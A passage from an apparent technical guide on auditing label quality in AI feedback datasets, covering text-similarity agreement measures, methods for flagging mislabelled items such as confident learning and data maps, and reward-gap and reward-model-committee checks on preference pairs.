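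The other dataset is CochraneForest, which Pronesti, Bettencourt-Silva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies*. Four annotators checked research questions drafted by a language model and edited them where necessary. Their final versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, which Pronesti and colleagues take as strong agreement on meaning. But the annotators all started from the same drafts, so their versions would have been similar even if they had edited at random. Fleiss' kappa was 0.06 for whether a draft needed changing.

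### Choosing a similarity measure

Cosine similarity between embeddings is only one way to compare two texts. Wullschleger and colleagues measured the speeds in this table on one graphics card, comparing two short lists of medical terms each time.

| Measure | What it compares | Typical failure | Comparisons per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Shared words as a fraction of all distinct words | Gives synonyms no credit | No model needed |
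| Edit distance | Characters to insert, delete or replace | Confuses words that look alike | No model needed |
| Embeddings | General closeness in meaning | Confuses related with equivalent | About 1,100 |
| Mutual entailment | Whether each text follows from the other | Some models struggle with longer texts | 80–100 |
| Language-model judge | The same, by prompting a language model | Depends heavily on model and prompt | 1–2 |

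Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" are two changes apart, so their similarity is 1 − 2/12, or 0.83, although one means high blood pressure and the other low. "Hypertension" and "high blood pressure" mean the same thing but score much lower.

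Mutual entailment uses a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. If P(a ⇒ b) is the estimated probability that b follows from a, the similarity is

√( P(a ⇒ b) × P(b ⇒ a) )

"The answer gives the wrong year" implies "the answer contains an error", but not the other way round. With entailment probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 in the two directions, the similarity is 0.22. The two comments are compatible, but the second could be about any mistake.

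Wullschleger and colleagues asked language models the same question in two ways. In the first, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. In the second, they had the model write out a probability. The results below show that the choice of method can matter more than the choice of model.

Embeddings are fast because the model processes each text once, and every comparison after that is simple arithmetic. Entailment models and language models must process each pair together. At one comparison per second, scoring the full table for 1,000 comments per annotator would take more than eleven days. But P_e is an average, so a sample of random pairs estimates it well. Scoring 1,000 pairs on the same item and 1,000 random pairs would take about half an hour.

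The choice of embedding model matters more than the formula used to compare embeddings. Parupudi tried 18 alternatives to cosine similarity. On ten models whose embeddings spread out well, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on average. On the other nine, mostly general language models, the gain was 0.055, but their correlations were still well below those of the first group. An auditor should therefore start with a model trained to compare sentences and use cosine similarity.

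### Annotators who make several comments

A critique often contains more than one point. If one annotator lists "wrong date" and "too long", and another lists "incorrect year", "rambling" and "rude tone", someone has to decide which comments to compare. Wullschleger and colleagues pair them one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best pairing. The similarity of the two lists is then

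2 × (sum of the matched similarities) / (number of comments in both lists)

If the two matches score 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 2 × 1.7 / 5 = 0.68. The unmatched complaint about tone correctly lowers the score.

A simpler greedy method takes the best available match for each comment in turn, but an early match can use up the only good match for a later comment. Wullschleger and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in practice, but lists of comments are short enough to use the exact method. Braylan and colleagues describe a measure that doesn't require one-to-one pairs. It finds the distance from each comment to the closest one on the other list, averages these distances for each list, and then averages the two results. This suits annotators who make the same point more than once.

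Agreement calculations need to include unmatched comments. For *CTI-HAL*, a dataset of reports on cyberattacks, Della Penna, Natella and colleagues (2025) had two people highlight passages and assign an attack technique to each. They paired highlights whose similarity exceeded a threshold and discarded the rest. In one report, the annotators made 22 and 19 highlights. Matching highlights by their characters gave 11 pairs, 8 with the same technique, and an alpha of 0.67. Matching them by embeddings gave 9 pairs, 6 with the same technique, and an alpha of 0.60.

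Both alphas leave out about half the highlights. They measure whether annotators who picked the same passage named the same technique, not whether they picked the same passages. If matches with the same technique count as 1 and everything else counts as 0, the formula for lists gives 2 × 8 / 41, or 0.39, for the first method and 0.29 for the second.

### Sigma and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure

Alpha compares two averages, so very different patterns of agreement can produce the same value. Suppose comments on different items are all between 0.85 and 0.95 apart, with an average of 0.90. If comments on the same item are all about 0.60 apart, alpha is 0.33, although every one of those pairs is clearly closer than chance. If half of those pairs are instead 0.30 apart and the other half 0.90, alpha is still 0.33, but half of them are now as far apart as comments on different items.

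Braylan and colleagues propose two measures that tell these cases apart. Sigma (σ) is the share of same-item distances that are unusually small, meaning that fewer than 5% of the distances between different items are smaller still. It is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure (KS) looks for the cut-off that best separates the two groups of distances. It is the share of same-item distances below that cut-off minus the share of different-item distances below it. Here it gives the same two values as sigma. (Braylan and colleagues also describe their KS figures as one minus a p-value. With thousands of distances that would almost always be very close to 1, so the published figures are probably the gap itself.)

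They tested the measures on seven kinds of annotation. For one of these, a set of 2,490 English translations of 250 Japanese sentences, they compared four distance functions. BLEU counts the word sequences two texts share, GLEU is a version of BLEU for single sentences, and BERTScore compares embeddings of the individual words. The fourth is an edit distance that counts changes to words instead of characters.

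| Distance function | Alpha | KS | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GLEU | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Earlier research suggests that these functions improve from top to bottom. KS and sigma give the same order, but alpha ranks edit distance as better than BLEU and GLEU. Two good translations of a sentence can share few word sequences, so their GLEU distance can be large, even though unrelated translations are even further apart. If unrelated translations have a distance close to 1, an alpha of 0.17 means translations of the same sentence are about 0.83 apart on average.

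The same translations have an alpha of 0.17 or 0.45 depending on the distance function, so the usual minimums of 0.667 and 0.80 are meaningless for free text. Braylan and colleagues recommend choosing the distance function with the highest KS and then reporting sigma, which they treat as a lower bound on how much of the agreement is better than chance.

Sigma can be misleadingly low when annotators choose from a small range of answers. If a third of all comments are the same stock phrase, such as "good answer", about 11% of random pairs are identical. Two identical comments on the same item then don't count as unusually close, and sigma falls to around 0. It helps to look at a histogram of the distances within items and between random pairs before trusting sigma.

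### Tests against known agreement

Braylan and colleagues judged their measures by whether they ranked distance functions in the expected order. Wullschleger and colleagues instead tested whether the agreement figures were right, which requires free text whose true level of agreement is known.

Their first tests used medical terminologies that list several names for each concept. They drew 100 concepts and, for each one, gave two simulated annotators a random synonym, as if one had written "heart attack" and the other "myocardial infarction". They then replaced a chosen share of the second annotator's terms with different concepts. They calculated the true kappa from the concepts and compared it with soft kappa, which is calculated from the words. They repeated this 30 times per terminology, and ran a similar test with lists of two to five concepts.

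The best embedding models, entailment models and language models clearly beat exact matching, word overlap and edit distance. Weaker models did no better than edit distance. As expected, nearly all measures were less accurate when true agreement was high, because soft kappa can reach 1 only if the measure gives every pair of synonyms a similarity of 1. Two annotators who agree completely will therefore usually score below 1.

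The second tests used real descriptions. One dataset had 336 skin images with captions from different sources, such as medical forums and research articles. The other was the set of 109 chest X-rays, with up to five radiologists per image. Both datasets also had standard categories, and Wullschleger and colleagues calculated a reference kappa from the overlap between these categories. It was 0.191 for the skin images and 0.374 for the X-rays. The table shows how far each measure's kappa was from the reference.

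| Measure and model | Error, skin images | Error, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.174 | 0.375 |
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 0.065 | 0.344 |
| Edit distance (Levenshtein) | 0.074 | 0.368 |
| Embeddings, PubMedBERT | 0.081 | 0.208 |
| Embeddings, Qwen3 | 0.053 | 0.197 |
| Mutual entailment, PubMedBERT | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| Mutual entailment, mDeBERTa | 0.072 | 0.282 |
| Judge, "yes" or "no", Qwen3.5 | 0.076 | 0.344 |
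| Judge, "yes" or "no", MedGemma | 0.005 | 0.258 |
| Judge, written probability, Qwen3.5 | 0.076 | 0.061 |
| Judge, written probability, MedGemma | 0.139 | 0.129 |

On the X-rays, word overlap and edit distance were almost as bad as exact matching. Embeddings roughly halved the error, to about 0.20. Only two measures had an error within 0.10: entailment with PubMedBERT, a small model trained on medical text, and Qwen3.5 when it wrote out a probability. The difference between those two was not statistically significant.

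Wullschleger and colleagues conclude that the best measures, with errors between 0.005 and 0.065, are accurate enough for practical use. That range is too optimistic, because it uses the best measure for each test, picked after the results were known. MedGemma's "yes" or "no" answers had the smallest error on the skin images, 0.005, but were off by 0.258 on the X-rays. An auditor without reference categories can't know in advance which measure will do well. The safest single choice in these tests was Qwen3.5 with a written probability, whose errors stayed between 0.06 and 0.09, but it still estimated kappa for the skin images at 0.114 instead of 0.191, 40% too low.

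A radiologist's description contains details that the fixed list of findings doesn't cover, so agreement on the text can differ from agreement on the categories even when the similarity measures are accurate. This may explain some of the error.

### Similar and equivalent texts

In the tests with synonyms, the replacement terms were random, so a disagreement might pair "heart attack" with "eczema". Real annotators are more likely to disagree about closely related terms. Wullschleger and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with three harder kinds of replacement: neighbouring concepts in the same terminology, more general concepts, and terms with similar spelling.

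With disease names from ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, all three made the embedding measures considerably less accurate but barely changed most other measures. Developers train embedding models to place related texts close together, but closely related diseases such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes are still different answers for an annotator who has to choose between them. With longer definitions of one to three sentences, the PubMedBERT entailment model was similarly affected. Only Qwen3.5 with a written probability was both accurate and stable.

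Negation causes the same problem outside medicine. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences with human similarity ratings and added a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. The embedding models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence in 52% of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, and in about 23% of pairs rated above 0.8. Cao improved the results by giving more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to negation, but recommends this only for tasks where negation matters, since it could worsen results on other tasks.

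Similarity measures can score contradictory comments as similar, which is a serious weakness for feedback data. "The dates are right" and "the dates are wrong" are opposite verdicts on a response, but they share a topic and nearly all their words. Chance correction doesn't help, because shuffling mostly pairs comments on unrelated responses, and the two verdicts are much closer to each other than to a comment about a pasta recipe. Soft kappa can then be high just because both annotators wrote about the same response. KS has the same weakness because it is higher for distance functions that separate topics.

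Shuffling comments only among similar responses, such as answers to history questions, reduces the problem. In the worked example, if comments on similar responses had an average similarity of 0.60, kappa would fall from 0.50 to 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. The lower figure better reflects whether the annotators agree about this particular response, which is what an auditor wants to know. For preference pairs and ratings, it also helps to calculate agreement on the label separately, because an embedding of the comment can miss the verdict that the label records.

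Wullschleger and colleagues recommend entailment models for short annotations and language models for longer ones. Their evidence is all medical, and most of the real texts were no more than a few sentences long. They tested two models of each kind, none with more than 9 billion parameters, so a stronger language model might do better. Comments on AI answers are often longer, mix several points, and cover matters such as tone, which have no standard list of synonyms. Before relying on any of these measures, an auditor should have people mark whether the comments in a sample of pairs make the same point. The sample should include pairs that discuss the same thing but disagree. Embeddings are still a good choice when only similarity matters, as in a search for the nearest neighbours of a suspicious label.

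## Finding single labels that look wrong

In many feedback datasets each item has only one category or rating, so an auditor can't compare annotators. The evidence has to come from the other items. A label is suspicious if similar texts have a different one, or if a model trained on the rest of the data predicts something else. (Preference pairs need methods of their own, such as reward models, because each label concerns two responses.)

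### Distance from the centre of a class

The simplest embedding method requires no training. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems*, embed every text and average the embeddings for each label to find the centre of that class. They then rank the texts by straight-line distance from their class centre and check the most distant first.

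They tried this on about 2,000 sentences that crowdworkers had written for a banking assistant, 51 of which were errors. With the best embeddings, the first 10% of the ranking contained 38% of the errors, compared with 27% when they ranked the shortest sentences first. In another test, they planted errors by moving sentences between classes, and the first 10% contained 74–84% of the planted errors. Real errors are harder to find because they tend to resemble the class they are in. For example, "How much money do I have available" was an error in the class for withdrawal limits.

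A text far from the centre can also be correct but unusual. Larson and colleagues gave such texts to crowdworkers as starting points for more varied data, so deleting every distant text would be a mistake.

The method also assumes that each class forms a single cluster. Suppose "harmful" covers insults, with embeddings near (1, 0), and instructions for fraud, near (0, 1). The centre is (0.5, 0.5), about 0.71 from every correctly labelled item. A harmless text mislabelled "harmful" could lie at the centre and look like the most typical item in the class.

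### Nearest neighbours

Neighbour methods avoid this problem because they compare an item only with the texts closest to it. Suppose an annotator labelled a response "harmless", but nine of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "harmful". The share of neighbours with a different label is 0.9, which makes the label very suspicious.

Some researchers instead use the entropy of the neighbours' labels, which measures how mixed they are. If p is the share of each label among the neighbours, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. For two labels it runs from 0, when all neighbours have the same label, to 1, when they are evenly split. Here it is 0.47. The table shows how the two scores differ.

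| Neighbours | Item's own label | Share with another label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 harmful, 1 harmless | Harmless | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 9 harmful, 1 harmless | Harmful | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 5 harmful, 5 harmless | Harmless | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 10 harmful | Harmless | 1.0 | 0.00 |

Entropy doesn't depend on the item's own label, so the first two rows get the same score although only the first looks wrong. The last row is the most suspicious, but its entropy is 0. High entropy flags regions where labels are mixed, which may be because the guidelines are unclear or the embeddings don't capture the difference between the labels. Entropy is therefore useful for revising guidelines, but the share is better for finding errors.

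A third score uses only two neighbours. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, measure the distance to the nearest item with the same label (d_same) and to the nearest item with another label (d_other), and calculate

s = d_other² / (d_same² + d_other²)

A low score suggests that the label is wrong. If the nearest item with another label is 0.1 away and the nearest with the same label is 0.3 away, s is 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1. The score was developed for images, using embeddings from a model that learned from the dataset's images without seeing the labels, so wrong labels couldn't distort the distances. But if two nearly identical items have the same wrong label, each is the other's nearest neighbour with that label, and both get a score close to 1.

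### Held-out predictions

Another way to find suspect labels is to train a classifier on the dataset and look for labels that differ from its predictions. The classifier must not be trained on the labels it is used to check, because a large model can memorise them, including the wrong ones. Cross-validation prevents this. The auditor splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine, predicts the labels in the tenth, and repeats until every item has a held-out prediction.

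Klie and colleagues measured the effect of cross-validation by flagging every label that differed from a model's prediction, once with cross-validation and once with a model trained on all the data. Without cross-validation, recall fell by 64 percentage points on IMDb, a set of film reviews with positive or negative labels, and by 82 points on SST, a similar dataset. The model's predictions rarely differed from the labels it had trained on, but when they did, the label was usually wrong, so precision rose.

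If two near-duplicate texts have the same wrong label and end up in different parts of the data, the model can learn the mistake from one and repeat it for the other. It is therefore better to keep near-duplicates, and probably all responses to the same prompt, in the same part.

### Confident learning

Flagging every disagreement treats all classes alike, although a model may be much surer about some than others. Confident learning, which the Cleanlab software implements, corrects for this by giving each class its own threshold. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) defines the threshold as the model's average held-out probability for a class, taken over the items labelled with that class. A label is suspicious when the probability of another class exceeds that other class's threshold.

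Suppose ten responses have these held-out probabilities:

| Annotator's label | Probability of "harmful" | Probability of "harmless" | Threshold for this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65, 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Harmless | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.65 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.35 | 0.85 |

The model's predictions differ from three labels, but confident learning flags only two. The last response labeled "harmless" has a 0.65 probability of being "harmful", which is above the threshold of 0.60. The last response labeled "harmful" has a 0.90 probability of being "harmless", which is above the threshold of 0.85. The third response is labeled "harmful" and has a 0.65 probability of being "harmless", which is too low for a flag because the model usually gives harmless responses a much higher probability.

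The thresholds also give an estimate of the error rate. Three of the five "harmful" labels are above the threshold for "harmful", one is above the threshold for "harmless", and one is above neither. The method leaves out the last one and estimates that one in four "harmful" labels is wrong.

### Training dynamics

Data maps record how a single model's predictions change during training. After each pass through the data (an epoch), the auditor notes the probability the model gives to each item's recorded label. The average over all epochs is the item's confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability. An item with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15 has a confidence of 0.10 and a variability of 0.04. Its label is a good candidate for an error because the probability stays low throughout training. An item with probabilities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.80 has a confidence of 0.50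 and a variability of 0.31, which suggests that the item is ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

This breaks the rule against scoring labels the model trained on, but it can still work because models tend to learn common patterns first and memorise exceptions later. The early epochs therefore contain most of the signal, and training for too long inflates the average.

Data maps often take less compute than cross-validation, but not always. Shevchenko and Bruches call data maps the more efficient method, but theirs took ten passes through the full dataset, while their cross-validation took the equivalent of nine (four models, each trained for three epochs on three-quarters of the data).

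They tried both methods on three Russian datasets. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

| Dataset | Items | Classifier's F1 | Flagged by confident learning | Flagged by data maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts | 49,123 | 0.94 | 3.8% | 9.3% |
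| Acceptable sentences (RuCoLA) | 8,524 | 0.66 | 18.4% | 14.5% |
| Whether one text implies another (TERRa) | 2,337 | 0.64 | 35.5% | 11.0% |

The classifier is too weak for the share of labels it flagged, 35.5%, to be an estimate of the error rate, although Shevchenko and Bruches take that share as a sign of very noisy labels. With an F1 of 0.64 on two classes, the classifier would get roughly a third of its predictions wrong even if every label were correct. No one checked the flags, but some were probably right, since retraining without the flagged items raised F1 slightly, to 0.66.

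### Eighteen methods on nine datasets

The comparison by Klie and colleagues is still a useful baseline, although its models date from 2022 or earlier. It covers 18 methods and nine English datasets. Three of the datasets have one category label per text, and the other six have labels on single words or phrases.

The gold labels came from different sources. In three datasets, including SST and the travel enquiries in ATIS, Klie and colleagues changed 5% of the labels at random. In a fourth, a label counted as wrong if two annotators disagreed. People corrected the other five by hand, but for IMDb they checked only the labels that confident learning had flagged. Any wrong label it missed therefore counts as correct, which favours confident learning and similar methods.

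The table shows some of the results for whole texts. It gives an F1 score for methods that flag labels and average precision (AP) for methods that rank them. F1 and AP are not comparable. AP is the precision at the position of each wrong label in the ranking, averaged over all wrong labels. A random ranking has an AP about equal to the share of wrong labels.

| Method | Score | ATIS | IMDb | SST |
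|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction differs from label | F1 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Confident learning | F1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Low held-out probability of the label | AP | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Low data-map confidence | AP | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Leitner spotter | AP | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Three rankings combined | AP | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the neighbourhood | AP | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
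| Distance from class centre | AP | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Random ranking | AP | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The Leitner spotter shows the model difficult items more often during training and ranks items by their difficulty. The combined ranking adds up each item's positions in the rankings from three good methods, and it did best on whole texts. However, the simplest rule, flagging every disagreement, did at least about as well as confident learning on all three datasets. Most methods did far worse on IMDb, the only one of the three with real errors, than on ATIS, though confident learning did about equally badly on both.

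The two embedding methods were hardly better than chance. They also did badly on the random errors in ATIS and SST, so the way people had found the IMDb errors can't explain this. Klie and colleagues suggest that distances become uninformative in spaces with many dimensions. The embeddings may also have reflected what a review was about more than whether it was positive, and entropy ignores the label being tested. Klie and colleagues didn't test the share of neighbours with a different label, so we can learn little about that score from their results.

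### Rare but correct items

A classifier sees few examples of a rare class, so it often gives that class a low probability even where the label is correct. Most sentences in the RuCoLA dataset are acceptable Russian, but "unacceptable" made up 82% of the labels that confident learning flagged and 94% of those that data maps flagged. Confident learning uses a separate threshold for each class, but this didn't prevent it from flagging mostly the rare label.

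If only a few responses in a dataset are harmful, the "harmful" labels will probably dominate the list of suspected errors in the same way, and removing them would delete many of the examples most needed to train a safety model. Neighbour methods have a similar problem, because when 95% of items are "harmless", an item correctly labelled "harmful" can easily have mostly "harmless" neighbours. An auditor should therefore compare each class's share of the suspected errors with its share of the dataset, and rank labels within each class if the two shares differ widely.

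### Errors that repeat

All these methods assume that most labels in a group of similar items are correct. If annotators keep making the same mistake, the wrong label becomes the common one, and the correct labels may look wrong.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. Seven student volunteers checked every label over about two years, and the project lead reviewed the labels they rejected or were unsure about. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test documents, using predictions from eleven models trained on the original labels of other documents.

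Between 39.7% and 57.1% of the flagged labels were wrong or doubtful, depending on the model, but the flags covered only 10.5–22.8% of all such labels. The method's estimate of the share of wrong labels was 2–6%, compared with 11.8% in the review, including doubtful cases. Again, flagging every disagreement worked better, finding 23.5–38.4% of the wrong labels at similar precision.

The worst category was "letter", where 30.7% of the labels were wrong or doubtful and confident learning found only 12.3% of these. Most of the letters that the reviewers moved to another category were memos. With thousands of memos among the letters, the models had learned that such documents are letters. (The original release had no definitions of the categories, and Larson and Leach wrote their own, so some of these "errors" may have followed a convention that nobody wrote down.)

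A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily find more wrong labels. In Klie and colleagues' tests on whole texts, more accurate models were usually better at finding errors, but most of those errors were random. On RVL-CDIP, the most accurate of the eleven models found the smallest share of the wrong labels, probably because it had learned the dataset's mistakes.

Embeddings can sometimes help find inconsistent labels. Klie and colleagues looked at medium-difficulty inconsistencies in CoNLL-2003, meaning those that at least a quarter but fewer than half of the methods had found. Neighbourhood entropy caught 44% of them, while flagging every disagreement caught 31%. Entropy caught only 14% of the hardest inconsistencies, little better than the 10% expected from checking a random tenth of the data.

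### Language models as detectors

A language model can label items without training on the dataset, so it doesn't learn the annotators' mistakes from it. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (*Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 2024) tested this approach on four datasets in which each label records whether a text is consistent with a source. They gave four language models four prompts each, averaged the probabilities for each label, and flagged items where the result differed from the recorded label. Two of the researchers then judged the flagged items without seeing either label.

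The models disagreed with between 17.5% and 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. The two researchers confirmed an error in 6.2–21.2% of all items. Overall, a little under half of the disputed labels were wrong, ranging from 28% to 62% across datasets. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. GPT-4 and the other models tested are now old, so current ones would probably do better. Nahum and colleagues treated every label that the models agreed with as correct, so their study can't show how many errors the models missed.

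For ratings, Nahum and colleagues flagged a label only if it was more than one point away from the models' answer on a scale from 1 to 5. This rule excludes differences such as 3 versus 4, which are often a matter of taste. As with categories, the models were more often right when they were more confident.

Asking for a new label is probably safer than asking whether the old one is correct, because the old label could influence the answer. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) takes this approach. Three models label each item, and the majority label becomes the new label. A person then checks a sample of the disagreements and marks the original labels as correct, wrong or ambiguous.

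More recent studies vary in how thoroughly people checked the results. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an AI agent audited answers to medical calculations. For *LAMUS* (2026), a GPT model flagged sentences from court decisions, and researchers reread them in context. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares a language model's hate-speech labels with human ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) covers ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that classifiers often get wrong.

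| Source | Labels the models disputed | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | 17.5–39.4% | 28–62% of disputed labels wrong |
| *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* | 279 of 1,047 (26.6%) | Physicians agreed in 7 of 7 reviews |
| *LAMUS* | Not given | Wrong labels fell by nearly a fifth |
| *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* | 1,066 of 7,838 (13.6%) | Disputed labels not rechecked |
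| *Hard or Mislabeled?* | 35.6%, by both of two models | People put the share of wrong labels at 41% |

The physicians' perfect agreement is encouraging, but with only seven reviews the true precision could be as low as 59%. The result for court decisions is modest, since about four-fifths of the wrong labels remained. The hate-speech comparison counts differences from the human labels as the model's mistakes, although some could be annotation errors. For ImageNet-Hard, the models' total is close to the human one, but the models may have picked different images.

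A language model can also repeat errors from a public dataset if the labels were in its training data, and it can reproduce the annotators' misconceptions. It may also define a category differently from the dataset. For example, the line between a letter and a memo in RVL-CDIP is partly a convention, which a model can't infer from the two words alone. The prompt should therefore include the annotators' guidelines. If a dataset has none, the auditor has to write them first, as Larson and Leach did.

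## Finding preference pairs that look wrong

The label on a preference pair marks one response as better than the other. If an annotator misclicks, the "chosen" and "rejected" labels are swapped but the prompt and both responses stay the same, so unusual text is not a sign of a wrong label. A search for outliers in the text can find strange prompts and broken replies, but it can't show which response should have won.

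### What to embed

An auditor can represent a preference pair by the embedding of the prompt, the embedding of each response, the two response embeddings joined end to end, or the difference between the two response embeddings. Only the difference changes strongly when the label is reversed.

| What the auditor embeds | What an outlier suggests | Effect of reversing the label |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An unusual request | None |
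| One response | An odd or off-topic reply | None |
| Chosen and rejected, joined | An unusual pair | Small |
| Chosen minus rejected | An unusual preference | Every sign changes |

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for topic and one for quality. The chosen response is (5, 1) and the rejected one is (5, 0). Joined together, they give (5, 1, 5, 0), or (5, 0, 5, 1) if the label is reversed. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.98, so the error is very hard to see. Subtracting the rejected embedding from the chosen one gives (0, 1) with the correct label and (0, −1) with the reversed label, which point in opposite directions.

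An auditor could compare each pair's embedding difference with those of pairs that have similar prompts, and check any that point in the opposite direction. But embeddings mostly reflect topic, which largely cancels out in the subtraction, and no single number in them measures quality. A reward model learns which differences matter. It is usually a language model with one linear layer on top, so the difference between two scores is a weighted sum of the differences between the model's internal representations of the two responses.

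### Reward gaps

The reward gap of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. If the gap is negative, the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the annotator. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap into the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. For a gap of −1.5, that probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or about 18%.

A single reward model's gap depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their gaps. They give three examples:

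| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Average gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | "That's a tough one." | Detailed advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with a running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The first label is almost certainly wrong, and the second could plausibly have been the opposite. The average gap was negative for about 25% of the training pairs.

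To check what the gaps mean, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the HH validation pairs, then sorted the pairs by gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label for 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 95.6% in the highest. A strongly negative gap is therefore good evidence of an error, at least by GPT-4's standards. A gap just below zero mostly indicates that neither response is clearly better.

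The models that scored the training pairs had also trained on those pairs' labels, which pulls the gaps towards the recorded choices. Cross-validation avoids this, as it does for single labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, a comparison of cleaning methods, Yeh and Li (2025) average the gaps of eight models and flag a fixed share of the pairs with the lowest averages, between 10% and 40% of the dataset. A fixed share is convenient, but it flags just as many pairs in a dataset without errors.

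The 18% in the example is also not the probability that the label is correct, because the annotator's choice is evidence too. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a training method for unreliable labels, combine the two. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice and η is the share of labels this annotator gets right, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

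With p = 0.18, a label from an annotator who is right 90% of the time is still correct with a probability of about two-thirds. For an annotator who is right 60% of the time, the probability is about a quarter. For the first annotator, the gap has to fall below −2.2 before the label is more likely wrong than right. (This assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that the annotator is as reliable on close pairs as on easy ones.)

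### Committees of reward models

An auditor can also use reward models that other people have trained on other data, since these models are less likely to have learned the errors of the dataset under audit. Their scores are on different scales, so averaging the gaps between the chosen and rejected responses' scores would give some models more weight than others. Counting how many models score the rejected response higher is simpler.

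Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this for HH in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, using eight models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

| Models that agreed with the label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
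| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

A unanimous vote against the label flags 7.1% of all pairs, while a majority vote flags 25.8%. The majority rule probably finds more errors, but it also flags many pairs without a clear winner. If the responses are equally good and each model picks one at random, at least five of eight models will oppose the label 36% of the time, and all eight will oppose it only 0.4% of the time. The unanimous rule is safer for finding labels that are plainly wrong. It may flag too few pairs when cleaning training data, since Yeh and Li got better models on all four of their datasets by removing the pairs that a majority opposed.

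In one pair whose label every model opposed, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog, and the rejected one suggests a bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues had three annotators rejudge 40 pairs from each of the four groups, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. The more models agreed with a label, the more often the annotators did too. In the group where no model agreed, the researchers looked for the cause of each case in which most annotators also opposed the label. They attributed 64% of these cases to mislabelling, 18% to differences in taste or standards, and 18% to pairs in which both responses were harmful, false or irrelevant. These shares are rough because they come from at most 40 pairs.

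The annotators often chose "both are bad" for the harmlessness pairs, which may explain why the models disagreed so much on them. In one pair, the user asks whether to rob a neighbour late at night, and both responses give advice. A reward model has to give one response a higher score, so its vote on such a pair means little.

Eight votes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the models were independent and each was wrong on a quarter of pairs, all eight would be wrong together about once in 65,000 pairs. Reward models often share training data, such as UltraFeedback, so they will all be wrong together far more often.

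Some public reward models are too inaccurate to include in a committee. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested ten models on HH pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled. On one set of helpful pairs, Starling-34B scored the better response higher 80% of the time, but Beaver-7B did so only 25% of the time, much worse than guessing. An auditor should therefore test each model on a sample of trusted pairs from the same dataset before adding it to the committee.

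### Language-model judges

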